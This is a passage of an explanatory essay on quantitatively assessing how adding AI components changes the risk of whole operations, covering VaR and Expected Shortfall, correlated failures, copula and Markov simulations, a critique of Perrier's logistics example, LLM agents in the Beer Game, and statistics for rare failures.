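# Quantitative assessment of how AI changes system-wide risk

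## What system-wide risk is and how AI can change it

System-wide risk is the probability and size of losses for a whole operation, including losses that spread from one part to another. The operation might be a warehouse, a hospital ward or a bank's lending business, and the losses might be money, hours of delay or injuries. An organisation that hands one step to an AI system can raise or lower the risk of the whole operation, by an amount that depends only partly on the quality of the AI. In a quantitative assessment, analysts estimate this change by modelling the operation with and without the AI system and comparing the average and worst losses.

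The baseline is the same operation without the AI component. Without a baseline, a count of AI failures shows little about how AI changes risk, because clerks, drivers and nurses also make mistakes. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for baseline metrics wherever AI augments or replaces human activity. It also acknowledges that these metrics are hard to standardise, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

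### Why a model's error rate is not enough

An error rate is the share of a model's outputs that are wrong on some set of cases. Whether a wrong output causes harm depends on the system around the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) expresses the expected loss from failures as the product of three factors: the probability that the AI system fails on one use, the probability that the failure causes harm after the operation's controls have acted, and the average severity of that harm. Testing the model in isolation helps estimate only the first factor.

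Suppose a system that issues refunds errs on 2% of requests, a check lets through one bad refund in ten, and a bad refund costs 50. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 50, or 0.10 per request. Without the check it is 1.00, ten times as much, even though the model's error rate is the same. Nobody has yet validated Srivastava's wider framework empirically. Multiplying the factors needs no such validation, because it follows from the rules of conditional probability, but finding evidence for each factor is hard.

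Losses can also occur when no component fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the study of industrial disasters to argue that safety is a property of the whole system, which benchmark scores for components do not measure, and that accidents happen even when every component meets its specification. One of its examples is a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States, whose developers used health-care costs as a proxy for how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and forecasting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. An unreliable model also need not make an operation unsafe, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), if the rest of the operation keeps bad outputs from becoming hazards.

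### How one AI component can change the risk of the whole

AI most directly affects the step it performs, changing how often that step fails and how badly. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) gives the example of a lender that replaces manual credit analysis with an algorithm. Errors from fatigue and inconsistencies between analysts may become rarer, but the lender takes on new risks: the model may become outdated as economic conditions change how borrowers behave, applicants may manipulate the inputs, and biased decisions may break fair-lending law. Failures may therefore become rarer but larger, because an outdated model can misjudge every file of a certain kind until somebody notices, while a tired analyst misjudges only one or two.

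AI also changes what reaches later steps. The lender's algorithm may send more applications per hour to the staff who check documents, or pass on mistakes that those staff have never learned to look for. Their error rate then rises even though their own step has not changed. (Srivastava mentions a related case, in which reviewers treat an approval step as a formality.) An AI step can also stop an earlier error from spreading, if it correctly handles bad input that would have led a person to make a mistake.

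AI can also make steps fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail through one shared cause. If one check misses 10% of bad cases, another misses 20%, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case 2% of the time. If nobody knows how the misses relate, Srivastava's bounds put that rate anywhere from 0% to 10%, and a rate near 10% becomes a serious possibility when both checks run on the same model or the same data. Paté-Cornell (2025) makes the general point in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the chance of failure may be much greater than an assumption of independence implies. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure probabilities for separate components gives a false sense of control.

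When losses add up across steps, the average loss stays the same even if failures become more likely to coincide. Suppose two steps each lose 100 on 1% of days. The mean daily loss is 2 whether or not the bad days coincide. But a loss of 200 occurs on one day in 10,000 if the steps fail independently, and on one day in 100 if a single cause makes both fail.

### An example over 100 days

Tail risk is the risk from rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones. An invented example shows why it needs its own measures. A manual process costs 10 on 95 days out of 100 and 50 on the other 5. An AI process for the same work costs 8 on 99 days and 400 on one.

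| Daily cost | Manual process | AI process |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 11.92 |
| 95% Value at Risk | 10 | 8 |
| 95% Expected Shortfall | 50 | 86.4 |

The Value at Risk (VaR) of a loss L at level α is the smallest amount x such that L is at most x with probability at least α, or P(L ≤ x) ≥ α. The manual process loses 10 or less on 95 days in 100, so its 95% VaR is 10. The AI process loses 8 or less on 99 days in 100, so its 95% VaR is 8. Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, here the worst 5 days in 100. The manual process loses 50 on each of those days, so its ES is 50. The AI process loses 400 on one of them and 8 on each of the other four, so its ES is (400 + 4 × 8) / 5 = 86.4.

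So AI slightly lowers this process's average loss and makes it safer by VaR, but much more dangerous by ES. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases, which does not depend on how serious the losses beyond that threshold are. If the AI's bad day caused a loss of four million, the 95% VaR would still be 8. Raising the confidence level to 99% does not help, because the manual VaR rises to 50 while the AI's stays at 8. The mean responds to the bad day, but only weakly. The AI process has the higher ES once that day's loss exceeds 218, but its mean stays lower until the loss exceeds 408.

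Bank regulators ran into the same problem. In its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, explains that capital rules based on VaR disregarded losses with a probability under 1%, which gave banks a reason to hold positions with limited risk in normal conditions but large risks in the tail. The Committee's revised 2016 rules introduced ES for banks' internal models.

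A second defect of VaR is that adding up the VaRs of separate steps can understate their combined VaR. Suppose each of two independent steps loses 100 with a probability of 4% and otherwise loses nothing. The 95% VaR of each step is zero. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the ES of a whole is always at most the sum of the ES of its parts.

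When losses come in lumps, as they do here, ES depends on exactly how it is defined. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines it as the average of losses exceeding the VaR. Read literally, that gives 400 for the AI process, because only one day's loss exceeds 8. Averaging all losses at or above the VaR gives 11.92, the plain mean, because every day's loss is at least 8. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages exactly the worst 5%, which gives the 86.4. For smoothly distributed losses, all three definitions give the same result.

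Much writing on AI risk still relies on averages. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a given period, and *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* proposes a "risk delta", the difference in expected annual losses between the AI process and the existing one. Either approach would show a gain of 0.08 a day for the 100 days. Paté-Cornell objects that an expected value cannot support a decision by someone who gives extra weight to extreme losses. She also separates the estimate of risk from the preference about it, which seems right, because firms with the same estimates could reasonably choose differently. A large firm that can absorb a loss of 400 might choose the AI process, while a small firm that the loss would bankrupt might not.

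The day at 400 is invented, and it would take evidence to show whether AI components produce such days, but a similar pattern appears in other operations. *How to spot outliers* (2026) reviews early research on banks' internal loss databases, which found that extreme operational losses are heavy-tailed (very large ones occur far more often than a bell curve would predict) and that standard risk models can substantially understate them. *Assured autonomy* (2025) similarly argues that operational safety depends mostly on not failing when demand surges, disruptions coincide or sensors degrade, and rarely on being right on average.

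### Safety analysis without probabilities

Engineers have long used qualitative safety analysis, which is structured reasoning about what can go wrong and why, without estimating how likely it is. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they model the system as a hierarchy of controllers and look for control actions that would be unsafe. Analysts have only recently applied STPA to the most capable AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. These methods overlap in practice. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats a systematic search for hazards as a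 precondition of any safety case that deserves much confidence. Specialists disagree about how much estimates of likelihood add to these methods.

### Where the argument for numbers comes from

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) largely shaped the current case for a statistical comparison. Perrier argues that AI safety research mostly studies the accuracy, fairness and attack resistance of models in isolation. Organisations, however, use AI as one module among others, either replacing an existing component or adding to it, and a failure in that module is likely to spread. He adds that evaluations seldom include a comparable process without AI, so nobody can tell which part of the risk is due to AI and which part was there before. He attributes this partly to a shortage of data on what AI does in use.

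Perrier's remedy draws on two older fields. Operational risk modelling, which banks and insurers use to estimate losses from failures in their own processes, has methods for heavy tails and for losses that occur together. Reliability engineering has models of how systems with many components move between working and failing. Perrier combines these into a scenario model, which splits an operation into steps, gives each step a probability distribution of outcomes, links the steps and computes the total. He tries it on a simulated logistics chain with hypothetical figures. Little of the method is new. Paté-Cornell traces this kind of probabilistic analysis to the nuclear power plants of the 1970s, whose analysts also lacked a record of failures and took some of their data from submarine reactors. Perrier's addition is to apply it to AI, using the process without AI as the point of comparison.

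*CORTEX* (2025) also criticises existing assessments. It argues that most risk models give an AI system a fixed score, although its performance varies with time and context, and that such scores underestimate the odds of catastrophic failure. Kroll and colleagues share Perrier's objection to studying components in isolation but respond by putting far more weight on incentives, communication and organisational culture than on probabilities.

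The risks described so far arise in ordinary operations, where people use an AI system for its intended purpose and things sometimes go wrong. Separate work estimates the risk of catastrophic misuse of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), for instance by someone who wants help with a weapon. Both kinds of work use related methods, breaking a path to harm into steps and often asking experts for the probabilities. But large attacks are too rare to provide the kind of baseline that a warehouse gets from its record of normal days, and attackers adapt. Srivastava calculates misuse separately because it can do harm without any technical failure, and cautions that the probability of an attempt changes in response to the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and level of effort tested.

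### The evidence and what to ask of it

Paté-Cornell lists five sources of data for a quantitative risk analysis: records from the operation itself, surrogate data from similar systems elsewhere, tests, models, and expert opinion. Analysts can use much the same sources for AI. They can simulate a workflow with and without AI, test AI components in a laboratory, compare real operations that use automation with those that don't, search loss records and incident reports, and ask experts for estimates.

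Laboratory tests, loss records and direct observation measure different things. A laboratory test measures failures under conditions that the tester chose, and NIST cautions that the results may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. A loss record covers only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Even direct observation can miss rare failures. If each day of the AI process above carries an independent 1% chance of the costly failure, a firm that tries the process for 100 days has a 37% chance of seeing no such failure. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), from the National Academies, reports an observation by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology that measurement choices affect what counts as a risk and how severe people think it is. Anyone comparing an operation with and without AI therefore needs to establish what each figure measures,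 and against what baseline, before using it.

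## Simulating a workflow with and without AI

Perrier's scenario model offers a method for simulating a firm's operation with and without AI before the firm buys anything. The method needs records of how the existing steps behave, which many firms have. It also needs a description of how the AI version of a step behaves on ordinary days and on very bad ones. Few firms have that yet, so the analyst has to assume part of it, and those assumptions strongly affect the results.

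### The method step by step

The analyst splits the workflow into steps and assigns each one a random variable, such as its cost or duration. Each variable gets a baseline distribution, preferably one fitted to the firm's records from before it used AI. Where AI takes over a step, the analyst replaces the baseline with a new distribution. There is rarely enough data on the AI itself, so Perrier takes the new distribution from a comparable process, such as older warehouse machinery, and calls it a lookalike distribution.

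The fourth task is to link the steps, because a bad forecast in the morning can slow down the warehouse in the afternoon. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one random outcome for every step, combines them into a total for one simulated day, and repeats this many times. The analyst calculates the mean, VaR and ES from these daily totals.

Finally, the analyst compares three versions of the workflow: no AI, partial AI (only some steps change) and full AI (every step that can change does). Only the AI distributions and the links between steps change in the simulation, so any difference in the totals must come from them. In a real warehouse, new robots tend to arrive with new shelving and new managers, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

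Three versions may still be too few, because a chain of three steps has eight possible combinations of AI and non-AI steps. If forecasting and delivery both switch to AI between the partial and the full version, the totals alone can't show which switch caused a change.

### Ordinary performance and rare failures

Perrier describes an AI component with a mixture distribution. With probability 1 − ε the component performs normally and its outcome T comes from the lookalike distribution. With a small probability ε it fails badly, and the outcome Z comes from a separate, heavy-tailed distribution. The probability that the outcome is at most t is then

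F(t) = (1 − ε) F_T(t) + ε F_Z(t),

where F_T and F_Z are the same probabilities for normal performance and for failures. Experts would guess ε and the heaviness of the tail at first, and the firm would revise both as incidents came in.

Perrier's warehouse example shows how much depends on the second part of the mixture. Manual picking takes 10 time units on average. Robots take 8 on an ordinary day but fail drastically 2% of the time. Whether the robots are worth using depends on m, the average length of a failure. Perrier doesn't work this out, but his distributions provide enough information to do it.

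The robots' overall mean is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × m, which exceeds the manual 10 only if m is above 108. The 95% ES is much more sensitive. Failures make up two-fifths of the worst 5% of days, and ordinary slow days, which average about 15.8, make up the rest. The robots' ES is therefore about 0.4m + 9.5, against 21.3 for manual picking, and the robots do worse once m is above 30. (This assumes that every failure takes longer than an ordinary slow day.)

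If failures last less than 30 units on average, the robots are better by both measures, and if they last more than 108, the robots are worse by both. Between those values, the robots lower the average but worsen the tail. Whether an analyst finds that AI has hidden tail risk therefore depends on the value chosen for m. A value in the middle of that range shows hidden tail risk, while a value of 20 shows none.

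### Linking the steps with a copula

The simplest way to model a workflow is to assume that failures at different steps are independent. *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on an AI workflow system used in health care, reports that 97.08% of calls at the boundaries of its workflow succeeded. If failures are independent and equally likely at every call, five calls in a row all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten calls about 74%. The paper adds that real failures often share a cause, such as an upstream outage, and that retries or staff can fix others, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

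When outcomes are continuous, like times and costs, Perrier links them with a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution. The mathematical basis is Sklar's theorem. For any joint distribution F of outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ with individual distributions F₁, …, Fₙ, there is a copula C such that

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

F₁(x₁) is the share of days on which the first outcome is at most x₁. It gives the outcome's rank, so a value of 0.9 means that the outcome is at least as high as on 90% of days. The copula describes how the ranks of different steps are related, and it doesn't depend on whether the steps are measured in minutes or pounds. An analyst can therefore change the distribution of one step without changing the relationship between steps, or the reverse.

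Perrier links the steps with a Gaussian copula. To simulate a day, the computer draws correlated normal values, one for each step, converts them to ranks, and looks up each rank in that step's distribution. Suppose it draws ranks of 0.9 for forecasting, 0.8 for picking and 0.5 for delivery. In the baseline of the logistics example, these correspond to 19.2, 13.4 and 2.7, for a total of 35.4. With robots in the warehouse, the same picking rank corresponds to a time of about 10, and the total falls to about 32.

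A copula has to suit the relationship it represents. The Gaussian copula is a poor choice where extreme outcomes tend to occur together (tail dependence). It also only handles relationships that run in one direction, which is a problem in the logistics example. Perrier links forecasting to picking because a large understock or a large overstock can slow the pickers down. But he measures forecast error with a sign, so a Gaussian copula can't make both slow the pickers. If it makes picking slow when the error is high, it must make picking fast when the error is very negative.

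### Linking the steps with a Markov chain

A Markov chain suits operations that move between a few distinct states, such as working, minor failure and major failure. A transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the next state depends only on the current one. Perrier suggests that AI may make minor failures less likely but allow operations to go directly from working to major failure. The matrix below illustrates this with invented numbers. Only the first row changes when AI takes over a step.

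| Current state | Next: working | Next: minor failure | Next: major failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, without AI | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Working, with AI | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Minor failure | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Major failure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a workflow starts each day in working order and passes through three steps. Without AI, 11% of days end in minor failure and 2.1% in major failure. With AI at every step, minor failures fall to 4.6% of days and major failures rise to 3.7%. With AI only at the middle step, 2.5% of days end in major failure.

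The chain alone doesn't determine whether full AI raises or lowers the average cost, which also depends on the cost assigned to each state. If a day that ends in minor failure costs 10, full AI raises the average when a major failure costs more than about 39.

An operator that keeps detailed logs can use them to estimate the transition probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to recorded runs of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The chain has two end states that it can't leave, success and failure, and the paper defines reliability as the probability of reaching success within a given number of steps. A fitted chain could replace some of the guesses in a scenario model, but the logs would provide no probability for a failure that never occurred in them.

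Some evidence also suggests that an agent's steps are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability on long tasks falls faster than it would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, and concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated. A Markov chain can represent one form of this correlation, in which an early error makes later ones more likely.

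### The logistics example

Perrier applies both kinds of link to a hypothetical business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them, repeating all three steps each day. The partial-AI version uses robots for picking and leaves the other steps unchanged. The full-AI version adds a deep-learning forecaster and delivery by drones or autonomous vehicles.

| Step | Without AI | AI on an ordinary day | AI when it fails |
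|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, in % | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal(1, 0.8), about 2% of the time |
| Picking time | Gamma(5, 2), mean 10 | Gamma(8, 1), mean 8 | Pareto, 2% of the time |
| Delivery time | Lognormal(1, 0.5), mean 3.1 | Lognormal(0.8, 0.4), mean 2.4 | Weibull, probability not given |

The numbers after "Gamma" are its shape and scale, and those after "Lognormal" are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome's logarithm. The Pareto distribution is a standard choice for heavy tails. In the copula version forecasting and picking have a moderate correlation, picking and delivery a weaker one, and the total is the sum of the three outcomes. The Markov version moves through states like those above and adds up a cost or time for each. Perrier reports these results:

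| Version | Mean | Chance of exceeding threshold | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 12.97 | 0.17 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula, partial AI | 10.86 | 0.11 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula, full AI | 11.83 | 0.05 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov, no AI | 39.57 | 0.04 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov, partial AI | 40.36 | 0.06 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov, full AI | 43.94 | 0.11 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

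The threshold is 30 in the copula model and 100 in the Markov model. In the copula model, full AI lowers the mean by 9% and VaR by 29% relative to the baseline, and it makes a total above 30 less than a third as likely. But it also raises ES by 25%, so only the last column gives a manager reason to hesitate before approving the change.

Only one of Perrier's four AI results fits his conclusion that AI adoption "typically lowers mean outcomes but introduces heavier tails". In the copula model, partial AI lowers both the mean and the tail measures. In the Markov model, both AI versions raise the mean, by 2% and 11%, as well as the tail.

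The two models also give opposite results for partial AI, which lowers ES by 11% in the copula model and raises it by 28% in the Markov chain model. The baseline means are 13 and 40, so the models don't describe the same warehouse, and the difference in results isn't evidence that copulas are optimistic or Markov chains pessimistic. A fair comparison would give both models the same failure probabilities and costs.

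### Checking the example

The following checks are not in Perrier's paper, but they use only the parameters and results printed there. They suggest that the copula example doesn't quite simulate what he describes.

The first problem is that the total adds a percentage forecast error to two durations. The error also keeps its sign, so a forecast that is 30% too low takes 30 off the day's total. The printed baseline mean of 12.97 confirms this, because signed errors average zero and should give a mean of about 13.1 (0 + 10 + 3.1), while absolute errors would give about 25. Between a fifth and a quarter of the simulated baseline days must therefore have a negative total, which makes no sense for a cost or a time.

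The forecast error, which is a percentage, also accounts for about 91% of the total baseline variance if we ignore correlation. The variances are 225 for forecasting, 20 for picking and 2.7 for delivery. The lower VaR under full AI mostly reflects the better forecaster, whose ordinary errors have a variance of 100. A more sensible model would convert forecast errors into a cost or a delay before adding them to the results of the other steps.

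The forecaster's "extreme" errors are usually smaller than its ordinary ones. Perrier adds the Lognormal(1, 0.8) component to represent occasional very large errors and says they are large compared with the ordinary ones. But they average 3.7, while the ordinary AI errors average 8.0 in absolute size. The largest 1% of "extreme" errors exceed 17.5, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary errors.

The robots' drastic failures are also hard to find in the results. Without any failures, the mean under partial AI would be 8 + 3.1, or 11.1, and failures that cause long delays should raise it, but the printed mean is 10.86. For a bell curve, the 95% ES lies about 1.25 times as far above the mean as the 95% VaR does. This ratio is 1.25 in the baseline, which is close to a bell curve, and 2.7 under full AI. Under partial AI it is 1.26, so the 2% of catastrophic days have almost no visible effect on the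 tail.

One possible explanation is the scale of the Pareto distribution. In its standard form the smallest value is 1, and with a shape of, say, 2, 98% of values are below 8. Most "failures" would then be faster than normal picking. This is a guess, because Perrier doesn't give the shape. Perrier doesn't give the number of simulated days either, so random variation alone could account for a gap of 0.2 in the mean.

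If the forecaster's and the robots' failures add so little, the heavy tail under full AI probably comes from delivery. Ordinary AI values would give a mean of 10.4 (8 + 2.4), but the printed mean is 11.83, so rare failures must add about 1.4 a day. Alternatively, a few enormous Pareto values could have turned up in one simulation and not in the other. Running a version with AI in delivery alone would show which explanation is right. But nobody can rerun the example from the published text, because the paper doesn't print the probability of a delivery failure, the parameters of its distribution, the correlation matrix or the transition matrices, and the address of its code repository is redacted.

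### What assumed tails can support

A careful analyst could fix all of these problems without changing the general method. But even a perfect version of the example would not be evidence that AI has heavier tails than the processes it replaces, because Perrier assumed that a robot fails catastrophically 2% of the time and that manual picking never does. The simulation only calculated what this implies for the total. If he had assumed instead that the warehouse crew occasionally goes on strike and that robots only ever slow down, the same code would have shown AI removing tail risk.

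He openly calls the results toy results and the scenarios hypothetical. The greater danger is that a reader might mistake the results for measurements, because they appear in a table with two decimal places.

The best reason to run such a simulation is that it shows which assumptions matter. In the picking step, for example, a warehouse manager who doesn't know how long robot failures last only needs to find out whether the average is under 30 units, over 108, or in between, which the manufacturer might be able to tell them. A repair contract that keeps the average under 30 units would make the robots better by both measures. The simulation also shows where more data would help little. If forecast error really did account for 91% of the variance, there would be little point in refining the ordinary distribution of delivery times.

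I find no equally good defence against omissions.

 A failure that nobody wrote into the model has a simulated probability of zero, however carefully the analyst varies everything else.

### When the worst step is the total

The way the simulation combines the steps into a total is also an assumption. Delays and costs add up, so a sum suits the logistics chain. Perrier allows for other ways to combine the steps but doesn't try any. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) studies workflows whose total loss is the loss of the worst step.

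In one of their examples, a drone flies through two rooms, with a different AI agent controlling it in each. The loss in a room is the negative of the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, so a closer approach means a higher loss. Adding the two distances would be pointless, because staying far from obstacles in the second room does not undo a near-collision in the first. They argue that the natural way to combine losses is to take the maximum for violations of safety, privacy and fairness, and the sum for costs.

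Suppose a workflow's loss is the largest loss among its steps, and a firm wants a level that this loss exceeds on at most 5% of runs. With two steps, the firm can divide the 5% between them, for instance 2% for the first and 3% for the second, and find the level that each step exceeds with its own share. The larger of the two levels is a safe upper bound for the workflow, because the chance that at least one step exceeds its level is at most 2% + 3%, however the steps depend on each other. Shabadi and Alur's algorithm searches for the division that gives the lowest bound, and for the sequence of agents with the lowest risk.

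They prove that the bound is nearly exact when the steps' losses are independent and the samples are large. They justify assuming independence by saying that safety is a property of an agent's behaviour, separate from its success at the task. This is not entirely convincing, because each agent in their set-up starts where the last one stopped, and a drone that leaves the first room at a bad angle may well have trouble in the second. Their experiments are more reassuring, since the estimates in artificial tests remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5, although they broke down when the losses were perfectly correlated.

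The choice between a sum and a maximum can determine whether a common cause makes things worse. In the earlier example, two steps each lose 100 on 1% of days. If losses add up, a common cause makes a loss of 200 far more likely. If only the worst step counts, a common cause helps, because the workflow loses 100 on 1% of days rather than on the 1.99% expected when the steps fail independently. The maximum is the relevant total for a firm that would have to close after a single serious accident, but it leaves out half of the harm when two accidents injure twice as many people as one.

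### A second simulation with hidden tail risk

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay submitted to the Cambridge–McKinsey Risk Prize, reaches a conclusion much like Perrier's using a different method. It simulates an organisation of 200 employees who consult AI when they make decisions. When staff adopt AI without controls, average errors fall by 38% and productivity rises by 54%, but worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%.

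The mechanism is correlation between people's errors. Hatmi writes the variance of the total loss from n decisions as

n p(1 − p) (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where p is the average probability of an error and ρ the average correlation between errors. With 200 decisions and a 10% error rate, the standard deviation is 4.2 errors if the errors are independent. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to 19.4, while the expected number of errors stays at 20. In the essay, AI raises the correlation because employees defer to the same system and because AI hiring tools select similar people.

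The tail of the loss distribution comes from a further assumption that, in 8% of quarters, the range of tasks the AI does well shrinks just as a shock hits the organisation. Conditions are normal in the other 92%. Hatmi takes the 8% from the rate of catastrophic failures in IT projects, which are at best a rough analogy for AI crises. Because crises occur in more than one quarter in a hundred, the assumption almost guarantees that the 99th percentile of losses falls in a crisis quarter.

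Other inputs can reverse the result for the mean. If employees are right about 80% of the time on tasks where the AI is right only 55% of the time, adoption raises average errors by 23%. Hatmi accurately calls the exercise "a stress test, not a forecast". He also varies five features of the organisation to see how much each moves the 99th percentile. The concentration of AI systems matters most, with a range of 13.7%, and the speed at which staff lose their skills matters little, at about 3%. This comparison is the useful kind of output described above, but the five features do not include the frequency of crises or the assumption that the AI gets worse exactly when the shock arrives.

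Two simulations with different mathematics both show average gains that hide tail risk. They shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence for this pattern, because the rare disaster was an assumption in each one.

### Putting real AI agents in a simulated workflow

A simulation can keep the workflow artificial but let real AI systems make the decisions, so that at least the AI's behaviour is observed rather than assumed. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. They pay for unsold stock and late orders, deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Small changes in demand therefore tend to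 grow into large swings at the factory.

The researchers gave all four roles to language models and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model. They compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 |
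| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 |

Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini cut average costs by 33% relative to the student teams, and Qwen-3 4B cut them by 77%. These percentages imply that the student teams' average cost was roughly 5,900 to 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run therefore cost much more than the student average, which fits the pattern of lower average costs but bad worst cases. Qwen-3 4B doesn't fit that pattern, because its worst run cost less than half the student average.

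The variation between runs also grew along the supply chain. With identical customer demand in every run of Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order didn't help, but a simple budget limit on orders cut GPT-5 mini's average costs by 25% and Llama's by 41%, and reduced Llama's variation between runs from 46% to 37% of the mean. Testing only a single agent's orders would have missed most of these effects.

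*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) suggests that AI can be steadier than people. In its experiment, language models also managed a supply chain, and their orders varied more the further up the chain they were, as people's do, but with much lower variance than in the human data. It is therefore a poor default to assume either heavier or lighter tails for AI components.

The Beer Game results still don't let us compare tail risk with and without AI. The table of maximum costs covers only the AI models, so we can compare GPT-5 mini's worst run with an average student team but not with the worst one. Some student teams may have had costs far above 8,644. Also, if a catastrophic failure occurs in 2% of games, the rate that Perrier assumed for his robots, 30 runs have a 55% chance of missing it.

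## Measuring rare failures of AI components

Perrier had to guess that his robots fail drastically 2% of the time, but an organisation with access to an AI component can test it. A few hundred trials are enough to estimate a failure rate of 2%. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is much harder to measure, and it still means ten failures a day for a component that handles a million cases daily.

### What a failure-free test proves

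Suppose a component fails with the same unknown probability p on every use, independently of its other uses. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a component has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total to reach 1 in 10,000.

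The 3/n bound means only that a component with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower. Good components often fail such a test. One that fails once in 30,000 uses is well within a target of 1 in 10,000, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 uses.

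Actual tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no instance of one undesired behaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the behaviour could still occur as often as about once in 930 runs. In the paper's own example, a small language model writes code to compare two secret values, and it fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. The model was given extra training to prevent this, but in 2,000 runs both the original and the retrained model typically show no failures, so the test can't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the retrained model did fail less often.

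Too few test runs also make it hard to compare an AI with a baseline. If clerks make a certain mistake once in 10,000 cases, 2,000 AI runs without that mistake show only that the AI's rate is probably below 15 in 10,000. The AI might be much better than the clerks or more than ten times worse.

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates expected of safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, which is still 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

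Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that a clean record is weak evidence that future trials will be clean. If every value of p is equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about one half, so 30,000 clean trials alone justify only about a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will be clean. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

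### Extrapolating from bad cases to worse ones

The rule of three treats every trial as a pass or a fail. When outcomes vary in size, as costs and delays do, moderately bad cases can provide information about much worse ones. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used for this extrapolation. Insurers are its main users, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies it to losses from business interruptions.

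An analyst can fit a distribution to the largest value in each period, such as the worst day of each year, or to every value above a high threshold. The second approach uses the data more efficiently, according to *Beyond the Norm* (2025). *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) suggests that it is often reasonable to set the threshold so that about 1% of observations exceed it.

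The threshold approach rests on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which independent observations exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the tail, and the shape ξ determines how quickly it thins out. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and the probability of very large losses quickly becomes negligible. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Far out in the tail, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare when ξ is 0.5, but only ten times as rare when ξ is 1.

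In the invented example below, an operation loses more than 100 on 1% of days, and σ is 50. A day's loss has probability p of exceeding 100 + (50/ξ)((0.01/p)^ξ − 1).

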